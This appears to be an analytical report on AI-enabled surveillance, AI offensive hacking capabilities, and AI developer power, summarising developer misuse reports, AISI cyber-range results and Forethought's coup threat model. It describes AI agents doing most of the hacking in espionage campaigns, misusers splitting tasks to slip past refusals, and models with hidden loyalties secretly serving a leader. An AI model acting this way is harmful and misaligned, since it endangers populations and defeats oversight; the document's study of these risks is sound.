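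Banned users may also come back. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025) reports that an influence operation, probably from Russia, returned and used ChatGPT to write prompts for other companies' video models. Developers can make this harder by sharing information about such users. In 2026, a tip from OpenAI about returning users led Anthropic to an account that was mass-producing political posts in Kenya.

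The effect of bans is hard to measure because developers usually lose sight of an operation when they close its account, so they can't tell whether it stopped. The cases suggest that bans delay operations and somewhat reduce the quality of their work, and that the public learns things from the investigations behind the bans that it would not otherwise know. The loss of quality matters most for difficult engineering, where the best closed models still have a lead over open-weight models. An open-weight model is often good enough for sorting posts and drafting reports.

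### How far to trust the evidence

For most of these cases, the developer is the only source. Al-Monitor's *Weapons, spyware and AI scams* (2026), a story from the news agency AFP, and The Next Web's *Anthropic details how Claude was misused for surveillance and weapons* (2026) both describe Lakana 360, but they relay Anthropic's findings without confirming them. Anthropic can directly observe what a user asked Claude to write, but its claims about who employed the user or what happened to the software afterwards are less certain. Several of the most striking details, such as the 6,388 profiles, come from the users, who may have exaggerated to impress a superior or a client.

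Anthropic also has an interest in reporting Chinese misuse, which helps its case against chip sales to China. But its report includes embarrassing admissions that its product helped build a national interception system and that its safeguards failed in ways it had to correct. The company would probably have left these out if it were writing purely for its own advantage.

In February 2023, the journalism network Forbidden Stories described an S2T surveillance product based on a brochure in leaked Colombian military files. Anthropic found that the product's capabilities closely matched what the banned user was building. This supports the identification of the vendor but does not show that the new platform had a buyer.

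OpenAI checked some of its Chinese user's claims against public posts. The user had described a hashtag attacking Takaichi, and investigators found it on several platforms from late October 2025. The user had also described a fake obituary for the dissident Jie Lijian, and Voice of America's Chinese service had reported such a hoax in 2023. These matches concern harassment more than surveillance, but they make it more likely that the user had inside knowledge.

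The two companies' cases also overlap. Anthropic found a Chinese police unit monitoring the X account of Li Ying, known as "Teacher Li", who publishes protest footage from inside China. Both of OpenAI's 2026 reports describe harassment targeting Li. The companies' findings are not fully independent, because both are American developers with similar interests, but they observed different customers on different systems.

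Neither company can see what governments do with their own models. China has capable open-weight models, and a well-equipped security ministry has good reasons not to send its secrets to an American company. The published cases may therefore overrepresent smaller offices, contractors and careless users, and provide little evidence about the largest programmes.

Klein told Axios that AI is making state surveillance cheaper and more efficient without fundamentally changing whom governments target. This fits the Chinese and Iranian cases, in which the targets were familiar: dissidents, religious minorities and exiles. It fits Mali less well, because the platform there monitors about 25 million SIM cards, even though the intelligence service may be interested in the same few opponents as before. Lower costs could also lead governments to monitor less prominent members of the usual target groups.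 For example, the Chinese dossiers included a college instructor at an institution affiliated with Falun Gong. It is unclear whether the office would have profiled that instructor without AI, because there is no record of whom it profiled when it had human analysts.

### What surveillance does to the people under it

A person who fears surveillance may avoid a protest, a web search or a friend without any official having to act. Legal scholars call this a chilling effect. It is hard to measure because it consists of things people did not do or say.

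The progress reports that OpenAI saw mention dissidents who became less active or gave up. But these successes were self-reported, and the dissidents had been harassed as well as monitored. Three of the targeted accounts, including Li's, were still active at the end of November 2025.

Researchers have had better opportunities to study how surveillance affects behaviour when a programme suddenly became public. *Chilling Effects: Online Surveillance and Wikipedia Use* (2016), by the legal scholar Jon Penney, compared monthly views of 48 terrorism-related Wikipedia articles before and after June 2013, when Edward Snowden's leaks began. Views fell immediately, and their trend changed from rising to falling. The comparison cannot rule out other causes, since interest in terrorism also follows the news. It also measures only reading, and people might stop looking up a subject but still speak freely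 about it.

An experiment can isolate the cause better. In *Under Surveillance* (2016), Elizabeth Stoycheff reminded some participants that the government might be monitoring them online. She then showed participants an invented Facebook post about American air strikes and asked whether they would respond to it. The reminder made people less willing to express their view if they accepted surveillance as necessary and thought their view was unpopular. But the post was hypothetical, and they might act differently in real life.

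Both studies cover surveillance before language models, and they looked at Americans or an international English-speaking public, most of whom had little reason to expect arrest. A Malian journalist has more to lose, so the effect there could be much larger, but the studies don't provide a way to estimate its size. The effect also depends on what people believe about surveillance. Lakana 360 could frighten only people who had heard of it, so by exposing the platform, Anthropic may have made some Malians more cautious on the phone. That caution could protect them, but it also suppresses some of the speech a censor would want to stop.

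The July 2026 Schneier on Security essay *AI Surveillance Is Being Supercharged—and It Will Chill Social Progress* extends the argument from individuals to whole societies. It draws on Penney's newer book, which identifies four things that make people censor themselves, especially in combination: surveillance, personalisation, uncertainty and authority. AI can combine them, as in the case of Lao Duan, a Chinese man whom the authorities blacklisted after he lost his job and could not repay his loans. When he visited Beijing, cameras recognised his face at a major intersection, and an electronic billboard displayed his name, his ID number and a message calling him untrustworthy.

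Schneier on Security mainly argues that if AI detected and punished every act that broke the law or defied convention, people could never show that some of these acts do no great harm, and social progress would become "impossible". Same-sex relationships and recreational marijuana were once both illegal and widely thought immoral. Public opinion shifted before the law did, and in the meantime some people had to break the law, or at least defy convention, to show others that no great harm resulted.

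That is too strong. The American civil rights movement won its main legal victories while the FBI was wiretapping its leaders, and East Germans brought down their government despite one of the densest informer networks in history. The essay replies that paper files and human informants look archaic beside AI. This is a fair point about capacity, as MI5's unread intercepts suggest. But many of those protesters knew or suspected they were being watched and went ahead anyway, often because many others did too. The argument is more convincing about the earlier stage, when the few people who hold an opinion or live in a forbidden way have to find one another in private. If the police can identify a group of twelve at its first meeting, it may never grow into a crowd large enough to defy a government that knows its members' names.

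## How could AI cyberattack capabilities be used against a population?

The surveillance systems described so far mostly used data that a state could demand from companies in its own territory or gather from the open internet. Someone who can break into computers can also reach private email accounts, foreign telephone networks and the civil registries where states record who their people are. The same kind of break-in could stop services that people depend on, such as electricity or hospital care.

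### From Mythos Preview to GPT-6.2 Astra

Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026. The AI Security Institute (AISI) tested the model and found it a step up from earlier frontier models (*Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*). It solved 73% of AISI's expert-level hacking challenges (The Decoder, *Claude Mythos can autonomously compromise weakly defended enterprise networks end-to-end*). It was also the first model to complete The Last Ones, a simulated 32-step attack on a company network, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts.

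The AI Security Institute found that a later version of the same model completed The Last Ones in 6 of 10 attempts and a second simulation, Cooling Tower, in 3 of 10. Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections* describes Cooling Tower as a simulated attack on an industrial control system, the equipment that runs physical machinery. Both simulated networks were small and undefended, and the model started with a foothold inside.

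The institute then spent five months building Zero Energy, a much harder network that two OpenAI models broke into this autumn. Constantin reported in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (2026) that GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 runs and GPT-6 Astra in all 11 that finished. GPT-6 Astra, released in September, took 42.6 hours and cost $429 in the median run. GPT-6.2 Astra, released in November, took 15.4 hours and cost $168, so the cost of a typical break-in fell by about 60% in under three months.

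The models received an objective and no hints. They formed hypotheses, tested them and built their own tools, which the institute had not seen models do in its earlier simulations. But Zorz (2026), in *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range*, lists several ways in which Zero Energy differed from a real company. It had no cloud services or real users, one of Windows' stronger protections was turned off, and the software lacked recent patches. Real networks also contain forgotten old machines, which probably make them easier to enter, though some have staff watching for intruders, who make entry harder.

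Results on real products are more mixed. Irregular, a company that evaluates AI models, tested whether GPT-6 Astra and the older GPT-5.6 Sol could find unknown flaws in real software and hardware. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports that the newer model had a success rate of 63% on easy challenges and 39% on hard ones, compared with 14% and 17% for the older model. Neither solved any challenges in the top category, "Elite". OpenAI still classes GPT-6 Astra as its first model to reach the "Critical" level of hacking ability. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) says that the model, given the right tools and access, can find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and work out how to exploit them without a person guiding each step.

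The institute estimates that the length of hacking tasks AI models can complete doubles every 4.7 months, down from the eight months it had estimated only three months earlier. The change raises the implied yearly growth from a bit under threefold to nearly sixfold. The new estimate rests on few models and only six tasks of eight hours or more, but it stays between 4.1 and 5.0 months when any one model is left out. METR, a research non-profit, found a similar doubling time of 4.2 months for software engineering.

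There may be no good update to that figure. The institute limits how much text a model can process on each task, and without that limit, Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 succeed too often for the institute to calculate a task length.

### Data that is not for sale

Hackers have stolen personal data for decades, and AI agents mainly reduce the number of skilled people they need. The first large case of hackers using AI agents this way came to light in November 2025. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) describes a Chinese state-sponsored group that used Claude against about 30 organisations, including technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. The group broke into a handful of them.

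Anthropic estimates that Claude did 80% to 90% of the hands-on work. In one sequence, Claude worked for one to four hours while the human operator spent two to ten minutes reviewing and approving its findings. At that ratio, one person could supervise about two dozen break-ins at once. But the operators had to check Claude's results, because it reported passwords that did not work and presented public information as important discoveries.

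By 2026 a group that Anthropic links to Russian state espionage had automated much of its operation, from creating malware to sorting stolen files. It mainly wanted information about Ukraine's government and military drones, but it also collected data about many people who had nothing to do with either:

- From a government technology authority in North Africa, it took more than 300,000 national identity records, along with registry data on over half a million companies.
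- It copied mail from at least eight organisations, one of them a national prosecutor's office.
- It took over WhatsApp accounts and exported conversations in bulk without alerting the owners. At least two former senior Ukrainian officials were among the targets.
- It gained access to live video from some people's cameras.
- It compromised at least three companies that run hotel Wi-Fi, so it received identifying details of the devices of guests who logged on. It then looked among them for officials and drone makers.

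The hotel operation was a small case of mass surveillance, because the group collected data on every guest to find a few. The identity records cover less than a tenth of the population of any North African country, but a national identity number can connect a person's entries in separate databases. Anyone who holds both these records and a stolen list of phone accounts or hospital visits can identify the people on the list without the guesswork of deanonymization.

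Anthropic shut down several groups of users it suspects are affiliates of ShinyHunters, a collective that steals data and threatens to publish it. The groups took more than a terabyte of data from one technology provider, including hundreds of thousands of national identifiers and millions of payment card records. They also got into systems at an airline that held tens of millions of passenger records. One French-speaking member ran an online shop for stolen card details that included a map of the victims' home addresses.

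Some of the affiliates attacked companies that store data for other companies, so people whose details were stolen may never have heard of the company that was attacked. A break-in at one software provider gave them data from about 200 of its customers, and another gave them data from thousands. AI agents did nearly all the work in one theft, which took about 34 hours and involved more than 40 organisations.

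The affiliates wanted money, but the same records would be useful to a police state. Passenger lists show who travelled abroad and with whom, and a government could buy or steal copies from the thieves. It could then use AI models to search them for a few thousand dollars. There is no public evidence that a government obtained this data.

As with the surveillance cases, most of this evidence comes from Anthropic alone. Microsoft described the same hotel Wi-Fi technique in July 2026, which partly supports the Russian case.

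### Losing power, hospitals and transport

Before AI could help them, hackers were already cutting off services and harming people they had not individually targeted. In December 2015, an attack left about 225,000 electricity customers in Ukraine without power for several hours. In May 2017, the WannaCry malware spread around the world and led hospitals in England to cancel an estimated 19,000 appointments.

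Deliberate attacks on machinery have been rare partly because each plant has its own mix of equipment. An intruder has to learn how that equipment works before they can do much more than switch off the office computers. A model can speed up this learning, and the Cooling Tower result shows that a model can already complete such an attack in a simulation.

One of the ShinyHunters cases hints at what such an attack could look like outside a simulation. Intruders at an energy company claimed that they could control the charging current of electric-vehicle chargers in customers' homes. A typical home charger draws about 7 kilowatts, so switching on 100,000 of them together would add 700 megawatts of demand, roughly the output of a large power station unit, which could destabilise a small grid. But the claim comes from the criminals themselves, and they may have had access to far fewer than 100,000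 chargers.

Attackers also need a reason to cause a blackout. A spy wants to go unnoticed, and a blackout would draw attention. Criminals have more reason to shut down a hospital, because it may pay quickly to get its systems back, and a government at war may want the damage itself. I therefore expect AI to increase extortion against hospitals and town councils sooner than it causes national blackouts.

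Alert staff can still stop an intruder. Starks (2026) reports in *Water sector passes, government sector fails* on simulated attacks that CISA, America's cybersecurity agency, carried out on two organisations with no reported use of AI. The testers got into both. Staff at the water facility quickly isolated and blocked the intrusion, while the government organisation failed to act on its own security alerts. Two organisations are a small sample, but Zero Energy had no such staff, so its results may overstate how successful an attack would be at a place like the water facility.

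### Messages stored for later

An intelligence agency can record encrypted messages now and read them years later if someone learns to solve the mathematical problem the encryption relies on. Engineers can then replace the encryption, but this won't protect the messages the agency already has.

Suppose a dissident's messages would still endanger her ten years after she sent them, and replacing the encryption on everyone's phones takes five years. The last message under the old encryption is sent in year five and must stay secret until year fifteen. If the old encryption were broken at any time in those fifteen years, an agency that had stored the encrypted messages could decrypt some that still endanger her. It could then use a language model to read its whole archive.

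Digital signatures prove who sent a message or wrote a software update. Someone who learns to forge them can deceive people from then on, but can't use the forgery to read old messages.

In early November 2026, Google DeepMind announced that its AI agents, guided by human experts, had found two weaknesses in 1024-bit RSA, a long-established encryption method that relies on the difficulty of finding the prime factors of a very large number. One involves getting around older protections on signatures, and the other involves factoring 1024-bit keys in bulk, according to Digg's *Google DeepMind announces AI-assisted research into two weaknesses in legacy 1024-bit RSA* (2026). Most websites stopped using keys of this length years ago, so the second result matters mainly for old equipment and recordings of old traffic.

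Lattice cryptography, the standard replacement for RSA, rests on different mathematical problems and is meant to withstand quantum computers. On 30 November, Anthropic published four papers of results about lattice cryptography that an unreleased Claude model had found. One paper describes a new attack, and the other three support the security of some lattice systems, as The Record reported in *AI "encryption-breaking" discovery is not a threat, cryptographers say* (2026).

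The attack requires a quantum computer and applies to certain lattice problems with a special structure. It runs in quasi-polynomial time, so longer keys add much less work for the attacker than the exponential increase that designers hope for. The Cryptography Incident Review Group, a panel of cryptographers, concluded in its *Initial Assessment of Anthropic's Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026) that the attack does not break ML-KEM or ML-DSA, the American standards for exchanging keys and for signatures. The panel expects the attack to improve, but advises organisations to keep moving to the new systems. NIST, the American standards agency, said on 3 December that it remained confident in its standards. Anthropic's *Security* page also lists a joint statement, dated 2 December, on the move to the new systems.

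A second warning from the same week is harder for outsiders to judge because it rests on unpublished discoveries about cryptography now in use. US officials urged a faster switch because of these discoveries, though they saw no "immediate and widespread threat". Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) said the discoveries were separate from Anthropic's work, according to The Record's *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat* (2026). A faster switch would at least reduce the number of messages that a later break could expose.

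### Finding flaws faster than people can fix them

Anthropic gave Mythos Preview to about 50 organisations in April under Project Glasswing, a programme to help defenders find flaws before attackers had a similar model. By 22 May, Anthropic and these partners had found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities of high or critical severity, according to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026). One was in wolfSSL, a security library that billions of devices use. The flaw would have let an attacker run a fake bank website that looked genuine, and the maintainers have since fixed it.

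Anthropic also scanned more than 1,000 open-source projects. Anyone can read and reuse their code, and volunteers often maintain it. Outside security firms, and in a few cases Anthropic itself, checked 1,752 of the flaws the model had rated as serious. They found that 90.6% were real and 62.4% were as serious as the model had rated them. By then Anthropic had reported 530 serious flaws to maintainers, who had fixed 75. Serious flaws took two weeks to patch on average, and some maintainers asked Anthropic to slow down.

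In May it was too early to judge the number of fixes, because maintainers normally get 90 days before a flaw becomes public, but the number was still low in November. VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) counted 37,966 findings, of which Anthropic had marked 217 as fixed. Nearly 12,000 of the findings, but only 15 of the fixes, came after September. The maintainers of curl, a very widely used data transfer tool, had rejected 19 of 34 published reports. VulnCheck sells information about vulnerabilities, so it competes with Anthropic for customers' attention.

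Three weeks later, EconoTimes' *Anthropic Says It Fixed More Than 18,000 Internal Security Issues* (2026) reported Anthropic's own figures of 5,087 vulnerabilities in 680 open-source projects, with 629 findings confirmed as patched. The two counts evidently use different definitions, but even on the more favourable one, maintainers have fixed only about one in eight vulnerabilities.

Companies are much better at fixing vulnerabilities in their own code. Mozilla fixed 271 in a single version of Firefox while testing Mythos Preview, over ten times as many as it had found two versions earlier with a weaker Claude model. Mozilla has paid staff and does not have to persuade a stranger that a flaw is real.

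A patch protects only those who install it. WannaCry reached English hospitals two months after Microsoft released the patch that would have stopped it. A patch can also help attackers at first, since it shows them what was wrong with the old version. If a hospital installs patches after 30 days and attackers need 20 days to turn a patch into a working exploit, the hospital is exposed for ten days. If an AI model cuts those 20 days to one, the hospital is exposed for 29 days, although its software has no more flaws than before and its staff work just as fast.

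From January 2027, Anthropic plans to give maintainers 30 days to fix serious flaws. The change makes sense if attackers with similar models will soon find the same flaws themselves. But a volunteer who couldn't meet a 90-day limit may miss a 30-day one too, and publishing an unfixed flaw reveals it to attackers who hadn't found it.

### Do attackers or defenders gain more?

People who expect defenders to win point out that a software maker can search its own code before releasing it, using the best model and taking as much time as it likes. Each version has a limited number of flaws, and fixing one removes it for every user who updates. Defenders can benefit even without the best model. When AISI had several frontier models attack its own systems, each found something worth patching.

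The opposing argument is that an attacker needs only one way in, while defenders have to close them all, including on machines that nobody has updated for years. Attackers are also getting faster at evading detection. The Russian group's AI agents checked whether security products recognised its malware and, if so, altered it until they no longer did. A spy agency used to have to spend time and money on this whenever defenders caught up. GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra also broke into Zero Energy in every completed run, even though it followed many recommended security practices. The NCSC, which reviewed Zero Energy's design, now warns in *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* (2026) that such models change the risks for every organisation.

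There is little sign so far that attackers are using the flaws Mythos found. VulnCheck traced 442 published vulnerabilities to Anthropic and knew of only two that anyone had exploited. This may be because defenders fixed the flaws first, but attackers also have easier ways to break in. The Russian group and the ShinyHunters affiliates relied heavily on stolen passwords and on tricking people, which patching would not have stopped.

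Both sides can be right about different organisations. A browser maker with hundreds of engineers probably gains from these models, while a regional hospital or a small country's identity registry probably loses, at least for several years. Organisations like the hospital and the registry often hold the records of a whole population or keep an essential service running. Anthropic expects software to become much safer eventually but agrees that the period before then is dangerous.

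Defenders may not have long to prepare. The Chinese company Moonshot AI released the model files of Kimi K3.1 Pro in November 2026. AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) reports that it did about as well as Anthropic's June model, Mythos 5, on three new simulated networks, though neither model completed the institute's hardest network. The organisations that received Mythos Preview in April therefore had a lead of roughly seven months.

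### Who gets the strongest models?

In June 2026, Anthropic admitted about 150 more organisations to Glasswing on conditions it set (Anthropic, *Expanding Project Glasswing*, 2026). OpenAI also restricts its strongest hacking tools. It planned to give its testers access to GPT-6 Astra's most advanced cybersecurity features before giving access to a wider group of defenders. Two unelected companies were therefore deciding who could strengthen their defences first.

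An organisation that the companies leave out has no obvious way to appeal. The companies also have commercial reasons to prefer large customers and political reasons to prefer allies of the United States, whose government worked with Anthropic on the expansion. A civil registry in North Africa needs protection as much as an American bank does, but it has much less to offer them.

Outsiders can't easily check whether the arrangement is justified, either. In *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update*, the security technologist Bruce Schneier calls Glasswing a "fantastic PR move", denies that Mythos is better than other models at finding flaws, and objects that Anthropic asks people to trust it without releasing the details. His denial is hard to reconcile with the AI Security Institute's tests, in which Mythos Preview did things that no earlier model had done, though GPT-5.5 completed one of the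 same simulations that spring, so Anthropic's lead was short. He is right to object to the secrecy. Anthropic can't safely publish unfixed flaws, but it could let an independent body inspect them. Inspection is especially important because a list of some 30,000 unpublished findings would be valuable to a thief or to a developer that chose to misuse it.

Restricted release does help some people who are not on the list. When a Glasswing partner fixes a widely used program, the North African registry can install the patch too, but it gets no help with software written specially for it. Access has also widened since October, when Anthropic merged Glasswing with another programme into three levels of access, according to Todd in *Anthropic Widens Access to Bug-Hunting AI. Remediating Is Still the Hard Part*.

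Releasing Mythos to everyone in April would have been fairer, but attackers would have received it on the same day as hospitals. A short period of restricted access seems justified to me, though the case for letting a company alone choose the recipients is much weaker. A public body could publish its criteria and hear appeals from those it turned down. It would need to be independent of the intelligence services, which have their own reasons to want some flaws left unfixed.

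## What could an AI developer do with the capabilities it holds?

The companies that control access to the strongest models can use them earlier than anyone else and without the limits they set for customers. They also have the computers to run many copies at once and a record of what their users have typed. There is no public evidence that a developer has used any of this against a population, but each would permit a different kind of misuse by different people inside the company.

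### What a developer holds

Developers often use a new model internally for months before they release it. During that time, a model that hacks better than any on the market could break into a ministry or a newspaper whose defenders have never faced anything like it. Executives could order such an attack, and so could the few researchers and security staff who already work with the model. The same people could use what they know about a coming release to trade shares.

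Developers also keep versions of their models without the usual safeguards, partly because testers need them to measure what a model can do. When METR (2026) evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June, OpenAI supplied the final model and a "railfree" version. Such a version would probably produce the dossiers and profiling software that commercial models sometimes refuse to write. An employee with access to it would not have to disguise the task or split it into harmless-looking pieces the way the Iranian users of Claude did.

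With enough computing capacity, an AI developer could search all of its data instead of a sample. If a billion users each exchange 2,000 words a week with a chatbot, that comes to about 140 trillion tokens a year. At 10 cents per million tokens, a model could read all of it for about $14 million. A junior employee could hardly run a job that size unnoticed, so it would take an executive or whoever decides how the company uses its computers.

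Users' conversations with an AI system include things they would not post online, such as medical symptoms, affairs and drafts of resignation letters. One engineer or safety reviewer with access could look up the conversations of a former partner or a journalist. Sorting all users by politics or debt would take a team, or an executive with enough AI agents to do the team's work.

Personal agents give a developer more access because users connect them to their mail, calendars and payment accounts. The mail includes messages from people who never agreed to the developer's terms. A developer could change an agent's instructions to make it copy a user's contacts or favour some news and products over others. The engineers who ship updates could make such a change, and a single update can reach every user.

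### "AI-Enabled Coups"

Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, is the fullest account of how a few people might use such capabilities to seize a state. It covers future AI systems that surpass top human experts at strategy, persuasion, weapons design and hacking. It identifies the leaders of AI projects, heads of state and military officials as the most likely plotters. Its argument is based on three dangers.

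A developer could keep exclusive access to its most capable systems. If everyone had such systems, rival groups could keep each other in check. But rising training costs may leave fewer developers, and a government might merge the remaining ones into a single project. Inside a company, executives could restrict the strongest model to themselves on security grounds. Once AI does the research, they may not even need to share that model with researchers.

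Another danger is that AI systems could be openly loyal to a leader. Forethought imagines a company that trains an AI system to replace its senior engineers and follow any legal instruction. Some engineers want it to refuse unethical instructions too, but managers say this would harm productivity. The finished system therefore follows legal but unethical instructions, possibly including some that help prepare a coup.

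AI systems could also have hidden loyalties, appearing to serve the public or their owner while secretly serving someone else. A chief executive could tell an obedient AI workforce to build a hidden loyalty into the next generation of models. Those models would build it into their successors, some of which would eventually run military equipment. Forethought concedes that this would have been very hard to do secretly in 2025, because it required a lot of technical work by people who might have noticed.

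All three dangers grow when AI replaces staff. Today an executive who wanted to search users' conversations for a politician's secrets would need people to write the search, run it and keep quiet. If the plan needs 50 people, and each has a 5% chance of refusing or telling a journalist, the chance that none of them does is about 8%. If agents do most of the work and the plan needs only five people, the chance rises to 77%. The 5% is invented, and real colleagues influence one another, but a plan that needs fewer people is clearly less likely to be refused or exposed. Adding more agents doesn't replace the safeguard that staff provide, because copies of a model have had the same training, so if one accepts an order, the rest probably will too.

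Amodei's worry about autocrats is the same argument applied to a state. A ruler who replaced analysts, clerks and police officers with loyal AI systems could keep a surveillance system running even if most of the former staff thought it was wrong.

### Objections, and what Mythos changes

A developer can't easily dominate anyone while its rivals are close behind. Mythos 5 had been out for only five months when Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro roughly matched it in some hacking tests. Forethought agrees that a single leading project would be much more dangerous than several, but argues that the leader could widen its lead once AI speeds up AI research.

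There are early signs of that condition, though not of the runaway lead. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR judged it plausible that the models Anthropic had in mid-July had crossed the company's early-warning threshold in this area. METR agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from those models was low.

Companies also depend on suppliers and on customers who can leave. Courts can order them to stop, and police can enter their data centres. AI companies have no soldiers, and most of Forethought's military routes to a coup require armed forces to have deployed fully autonomous weapons first. A coup by an AI company therefore looks remote in 2026. These checks offer less protection against quieter abuses, such as a company reading its users' conversations. A company can do that without a lead over its rivals, and courts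 and customers can react only if they find out.

The lack of any known case should lower one's estimate of how willing today's executives are to try. But it is weak evidence about what would happen with the systems Forethought describes, because no executive has had them yet. A successful hidden loyalty would also go undetected by design.

Anthropic's restricted release of Mythos in April 2026 was a case of exclusive access, though on a much smaller scale than Forethought has in mind. Because such a model does work that used to take a team of skilled hackers, fewer people would have to join a plot to disrupt a country at a chosen moment, such as the week of a disputed election.

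Project Glasswing makes this kind of disruption harder, but it also lets one company decide who can prepare. If control of a model matters that much, a faction planning to seize power has good reason to bribe, pressure or infiltrate the company that controls it. The danger would then exist even if the company's leaders had good intentions.

Mythos has its largest effect on access to data. A few insiders with a model of this class could plausibly break into a poorly defended registry or mail server, and they would not need an army to use what they found. Mythos does not bring the military scenarios much closer, because there are no autonomous armies for it to hack.

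### What developers already do with users' conversations

Developers scan conversations for misuse, which is how Anthropic found the Malian platform. Like mass surveillance, this scanning covers people who are not suspected of anything, but its purpose is much narrower. To widen that purpose, a developer would mainly have to change what the software looks for.

Sometimes the scanning leads to an arrest. In September 2026, a woman in Florida allegedly told Claude that she would "shoot up" the Lee County Sheriff's Office, and the next day that she had a new gun. According to the arrest report, software flagged the messages and a human review team passed them to law enforcement. *‘You are never truly anonymous’* (Constantin, 2026) reports that deputies arrested her at home and that she faces a felony charge over written threats. The sheriff says she told deputies she used AI like a "diary".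 Anthropic had not commented publicly on the case. Its privacy policy allows it to share personal data when it believes in good faith that this is reasonably necessary to prevent serious harm.

Slashdot's *Anthropic Reports Florida Woman's Claude 'Diary' Threat to Law Enforcement* (2026), citing Tom's Hardware, reports that the Florida case is at least the third Claude conversation to reach the police since August. The San Francisco Focal's *Anthropic Reported Users to SFPD for Threats Made in Claude Chats* (2026) summarises police records that the San Francisco Standard obtained, which show that Anthropic reported threats against its staff or offices to the city's police at least nine times during the year. Five of the threats came from conversations with Claude or the company's customer support, and in all five cases Anthropic gave the police details that identified the user, such as names,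 phone numbers and billing addresses.

Anthropic's employees doubted some of these threats. In July, a user told Claude they were taking 20 pounds of explosives to the company's headquarters that afternoon. Anthropic filed its report the next day, and its analyst told the police he did not find the threat credible because no attack had happened. In August, a man wrote that he had bought a rifle and had Amodei "in his sights"; he later told the Standard he had been joking. Anthropic also reported a man in Oklahoma for threatening to bring a pistol to its office over a refund. Its security employee had found a history of violence in the man's criminal record and did consider this threat credible. The man himself said the company had done what it was supposed to do.

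OpenAI faces the opposite complaint. A woman suing the company as Jane Doe alleges that ChatGPT fed the delusions of a former partner who was stalking her. She says that OpenAI deactivated his account in August 2025, that human reviewers then restored it, and that the company warned none of the people named in his logs (Hoodline, 2026). She says she sent OpenAI a formal notice of abuse that November, which it acknowledged but did not follow up. According to the complaint, police arrested the man in January 2026 on four felony counts, including one for communicating a bomb threat. No court has ruled on her allegations.

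A company that reports every alarming message will send armed officers to the homes of people who were joking or unwell, but if it waits for certainty, it may not warn the police before an attack. Neither mistake amounts to mass surveillance, but the disputes show that private employees already decide which conversations the police hear about, and that users often don't expect this.

Courts can also make a developer keep conversations it would have deleted. In May 2025, a federal magistrate judge in New York ordered OpenAI to preserve ChatGPT logs as evidence in copyright suits by The New York Times and others. OpenAI objected on privacy grounds, and its duty to keep new logs ended that September. Doe's narrower request in the stalking case is for OpenAI to preserve one man's transcripts, according to Futurism's *Stalker's Best Friend*. Her request is easy to justify, but the New York order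 covered the conversations of vast numbers of people who had nothing to do with the dispute. Thieves and governments can also try to get the logs a company keeps.

### Anthropic and its critics

In September 2026, The American Prospect published a report by Daniel Boguslaw alleging that Anthropic is building an extensive system to monitor activists who oppose rapid AI development. He calls the approach "pre-crime". Anthropic did not respond to the magazine's request for comment.

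The evidence for the allegation is public, but it supports a weaker claim than the allegation's wording suggests. In an August job advertisement, Anthropic sought an analyst to "identify, assess, track, and investigate" threats, and listed activism alongside terrorism and crime. In a 2025 podcast, Keon Ellison, who manages Anthropic's security operations centre, said a contractor, Samdesk, had warned the company with about an hour's notice that organisers had moved a protest forward. Staff took an executive into a hotel through a service entrance. Another security manager said on the podcast that the goal was "proactive and predictive and preventative threat engagement". Anthropic also told The Wall Street Journal in July that it tracks concerning behaviour over time through a "person-of-interest process".

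Tech Times UK's *Anthropic To Track Anti-AI Activists Before Crime Using 'Predictive' Surveillance* (2026) makes a weaker claim than its headline suggests. It finds no evidence that Anthropic investigated individual protesters in the podcast example or used Claude to monitor them. The alert came from Samdesk.

AI companies have reason to watch for threats. In April 2026, according to Fortune (2026), police arrested a man accused of throwing a Molotov cocktail at the home of OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman. He was carrying a document that attacked AI executives and warned of human extinction. Many peaceful campaigners also warn of extinction, so a company that searches for people with such views will mostly find people who pose no danger to it.

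The record supports the claim that Anthropic follows protests near its staff and tracks some individuals it considers threatening, but not that it keeps a general list of critics. The worry is that little prevents the company from expanding this monitoring into such a list. Anthropic's usage policy forbids customers to use its products for predictive policing, but it does not bind the company's own security team, which could have access to far better tools than Samdesk.

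### What restrains a developer

A company can stop a curious employee with internal access controls, such as requiring two people to approve the opening of a conversation and recording who looked. Anthropic evidently has some limits on disclosure, because it declined to show San Francisco police the August user's messages and cited an internal policy. But controls can fail. In October 2026, the security firm Cathedral used AI agents to get into Anthropic's internal systems during a test Anthropic had invited it to. According to the AI Incident Database, Cathedral reported finding routes to personnel data and internal messages. Anthropic confirmed that Cathedral had gained limited access to business systems with contact details and basic account records. It blocked the access and said that Cathedral had not fully followed the rules of the test.

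Executives are harder to guard against because they can change the controls. Forethought therefore recommends that developers adopt security that holds up even against their own senior leaders, and that they audit their models, training data and training code for hidden loyalties.

A model can also refuse. Anthropic uses a document it calls a constitution to train Claude not to help anyone concentrate power illegitimately, even if the request comes from Anthropic. This training is meant to replace the employee who would have refused, and here it helps that the copies are the same, since every copy has learned to refuse. But the constitution covers general-access models, and a developer may have others. A determined insider could also split the work into tasks that each look harmless, or retrain the model.

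A developer can reprogram an AI system more easily than it can control employees who speak out. Employees can tell journalists or regulators what they saw if they are free to talk. An undated forum post, *What could be more topical on the EAF*, alleges that Anthropic put concealed non-disparagement clauses into severance agreements and backed down only after the public criticised OpenAI for a similar practice. An Anthropic co-founder described the agreements as ambiguous, which the post calls a lie. Even if employees are free to talk, they become a weaker check on the company as it needs fewer of them.

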